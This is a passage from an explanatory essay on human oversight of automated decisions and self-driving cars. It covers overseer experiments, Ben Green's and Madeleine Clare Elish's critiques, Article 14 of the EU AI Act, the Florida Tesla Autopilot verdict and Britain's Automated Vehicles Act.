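Suppose two fleets of self-driving cars each make 100 dangerous errors in a year. Alert supervisors in the first fleet catch 90 of them and intervene needlessly 30 times, for a total of 120 interventions. Inattentive supervisors in the second catch 40 and never intervene needlessly. Judged by interventions alone, the second fleet looks three times better, even though its supervisors missed 60 errors and the first fleet's missed ten. A fall in interventions can mean that the software is improving, that the supervisors are getting complacent, or that the company has moved its cars to easier roads.

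Engineers can learn more by replaying each recorded scene in simulation without the human's input, much as Olleja and colleagues did with near-crashes. The replay shows roughly which interventions the car needed, though the result depends on guesses about how other drivers would have reacted. Replaying these scenes can't reveal errors nobody caught that happened to end well, so the company also has to search its recordings for close calls in which the supervisor did nothing.

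### Experiments on human overseers

Researchers have also tested whether people correct automated decisions about jobs, loans and criminal defendants. Overseers usually have minutes rather than seconds to review these decisions, but they still don't reliably correct the mistakes.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some systems favoured one group, while others followed a fairness rule. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the advice of either kind. An earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024), reported that they largely ignored the advice. The two accounts are compatible, since someone who pays little attention to advice won't distinguish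 good advice from bad. Using the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, which having a person check the system did not do, but people's own biases still had an influence.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study in which judges followed 70% of a pre-trial risk tool's recommendations and overrode the rest. When there are only two options, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. If an algorithm is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a judge overrides it in 30, the judge has to correct 15 of its 20 errors just to match its accuracy.

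Most people probably don't reach that standard. In a 2019 experiment that the review cites, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than those who didn't, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. In sentencing, a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from the advice, which suggests some overrides add bias. But one recent study found a subset of judges who outperformed the algorithm. An institution that could identify such people in advance would have good reason to give them more authority. Judges also have to weigh things a risk score leaves out, so a departure from the score isn't necessarily an error.

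The review also found that, across 22 observational studies, risk tools were associated with less incarceration and slightly less reoffending. This supports giving judges the tools. But because the comparison was with judges working without tools, it can't show what the judges' overrides contributed.

Overseeing a system that is usually right is especially hard. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI system that they knew was correct most of the time. Helping them judge well was difficult. In one study, people who researched the questions online became more confident in the system's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Telling an overseer to take longer and look things up may therefore not be enough.

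### Green's argument and the reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the public-policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job. If they can't, the policies make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who checks it. The policies also shift the blame for bad decisions from the agency and the software's developers to front-line staff.

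Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly flags many claimants for fraud, and a caseworker has three minutes to review each flag. The office tells the public that a human makes every final decision. If a family loses its benefits by mistake, the caseworker could be blamed because they signed the form.

Removing the caseworker would leave the family with the same bad software and nobody to notice the mistake. Even a weak check catches some errors, and a person can consider an explanation that the software has no field to record. Green agrees that removing oversight alone would not solve the problem. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public approval.

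He is right about where the burden of proof should lie. But until an agency has evidence for something better, it should keep the caseworker and stop treating the review as proof that the software is safe. The experiments also mostly measure accuracy on average cases, so they are less informative about rare, bizarre errors, which a person may spot easily even if the software usually does better.

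### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known oversight rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. It requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
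- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law makes exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses.

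The list covers the right abilities, but an auditor can verify a stop button much more easily than awareness of automation bias, and someone can be fully aware of the bias and still have it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law concentrates too much on providers, although the bias also depends on the design and the setting in which people use the system. If an employer gives a recruiter 400 applications to check in a day, the provider's training materials won't help much. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company can justify it afterwards.

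These requirements are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in products. Cars, like machinery, fall under their own sector's rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

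Older systems get more time. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products that already work, but it also gives them a reason to describe an update as minor. A small update can still change how people use a system, so the test procedure repeats the human trials after every change.

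### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, raises a concern similar to Green's about front-line staff. In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, where the public focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them confused and out of practice. After the Tempe crash, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

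Elish relies on a few well-chosen cases, which can't show how often the nearest person is wrongly blamed. Sometimes that person is at fault. The Tempe operator, for example, was looking at her phone. But blame should depend on how much control the person had, and a test can help measure that. If 95 out of 100 attentive drivers avoid a simulated version of a crash, the driver who didn't avoid the real one has a weak excuse. If only 20 avoid it, the manufacturer should carry most of the blame.

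### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A jury in Miami had to divide the blame in this way. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla has said that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which would mean he overrode Autopilot's control of speed without meaning to supervise it.

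On 1 August 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The driver therefore carried most of the blame.

The case against Tesla rests largely on what it led drivers to believe. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court's pre-trial opinion mentions a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. Tesla also had reason to expect drivers to be inattentive. Kahn and colleagues report that the company's president admitted in a 2016 e-mail to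 missing motorway exits on Autopilot because he was absorbed in e-mails or calls. NHTSA later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November.

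Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company could behave very badly while causing a third of the harm. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue more convincingly that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensation, which would reduce the $200 million award to about $129 million. They also warn that very large awards discourage useful innovation. That is possible, but a company can reduce its exposure by describing its system accurately and stopping drivers from misusing it, which would also make the system safer.

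### The British Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle part of this question in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when an authorised self-driving feature is driving. The user-in-charge generally commits no offence because of how the car drives, for instance if it speeds or runs a red light, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. If someone is hurt, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

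The protection doesn't extend to Level 2 systems, so a driver like McGee would still be responsible for the crash. The Act also addresses the marketing issue in the Florida case by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. As of 2025, the government aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

This is fairer than making a passenger with no real control answer for the software, but the handover is a weak point. The immunity ends when the person takes control or when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out. A few seconds could therefore decide whether the company answers for a slow response or the person in the seat faces a criminal case. If the allowance were ten seconds, about eight in 1,000 readers in the takeover example would not yet have touched the controls. Regulators should test the allowance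 on tired and distracted people before setting it.
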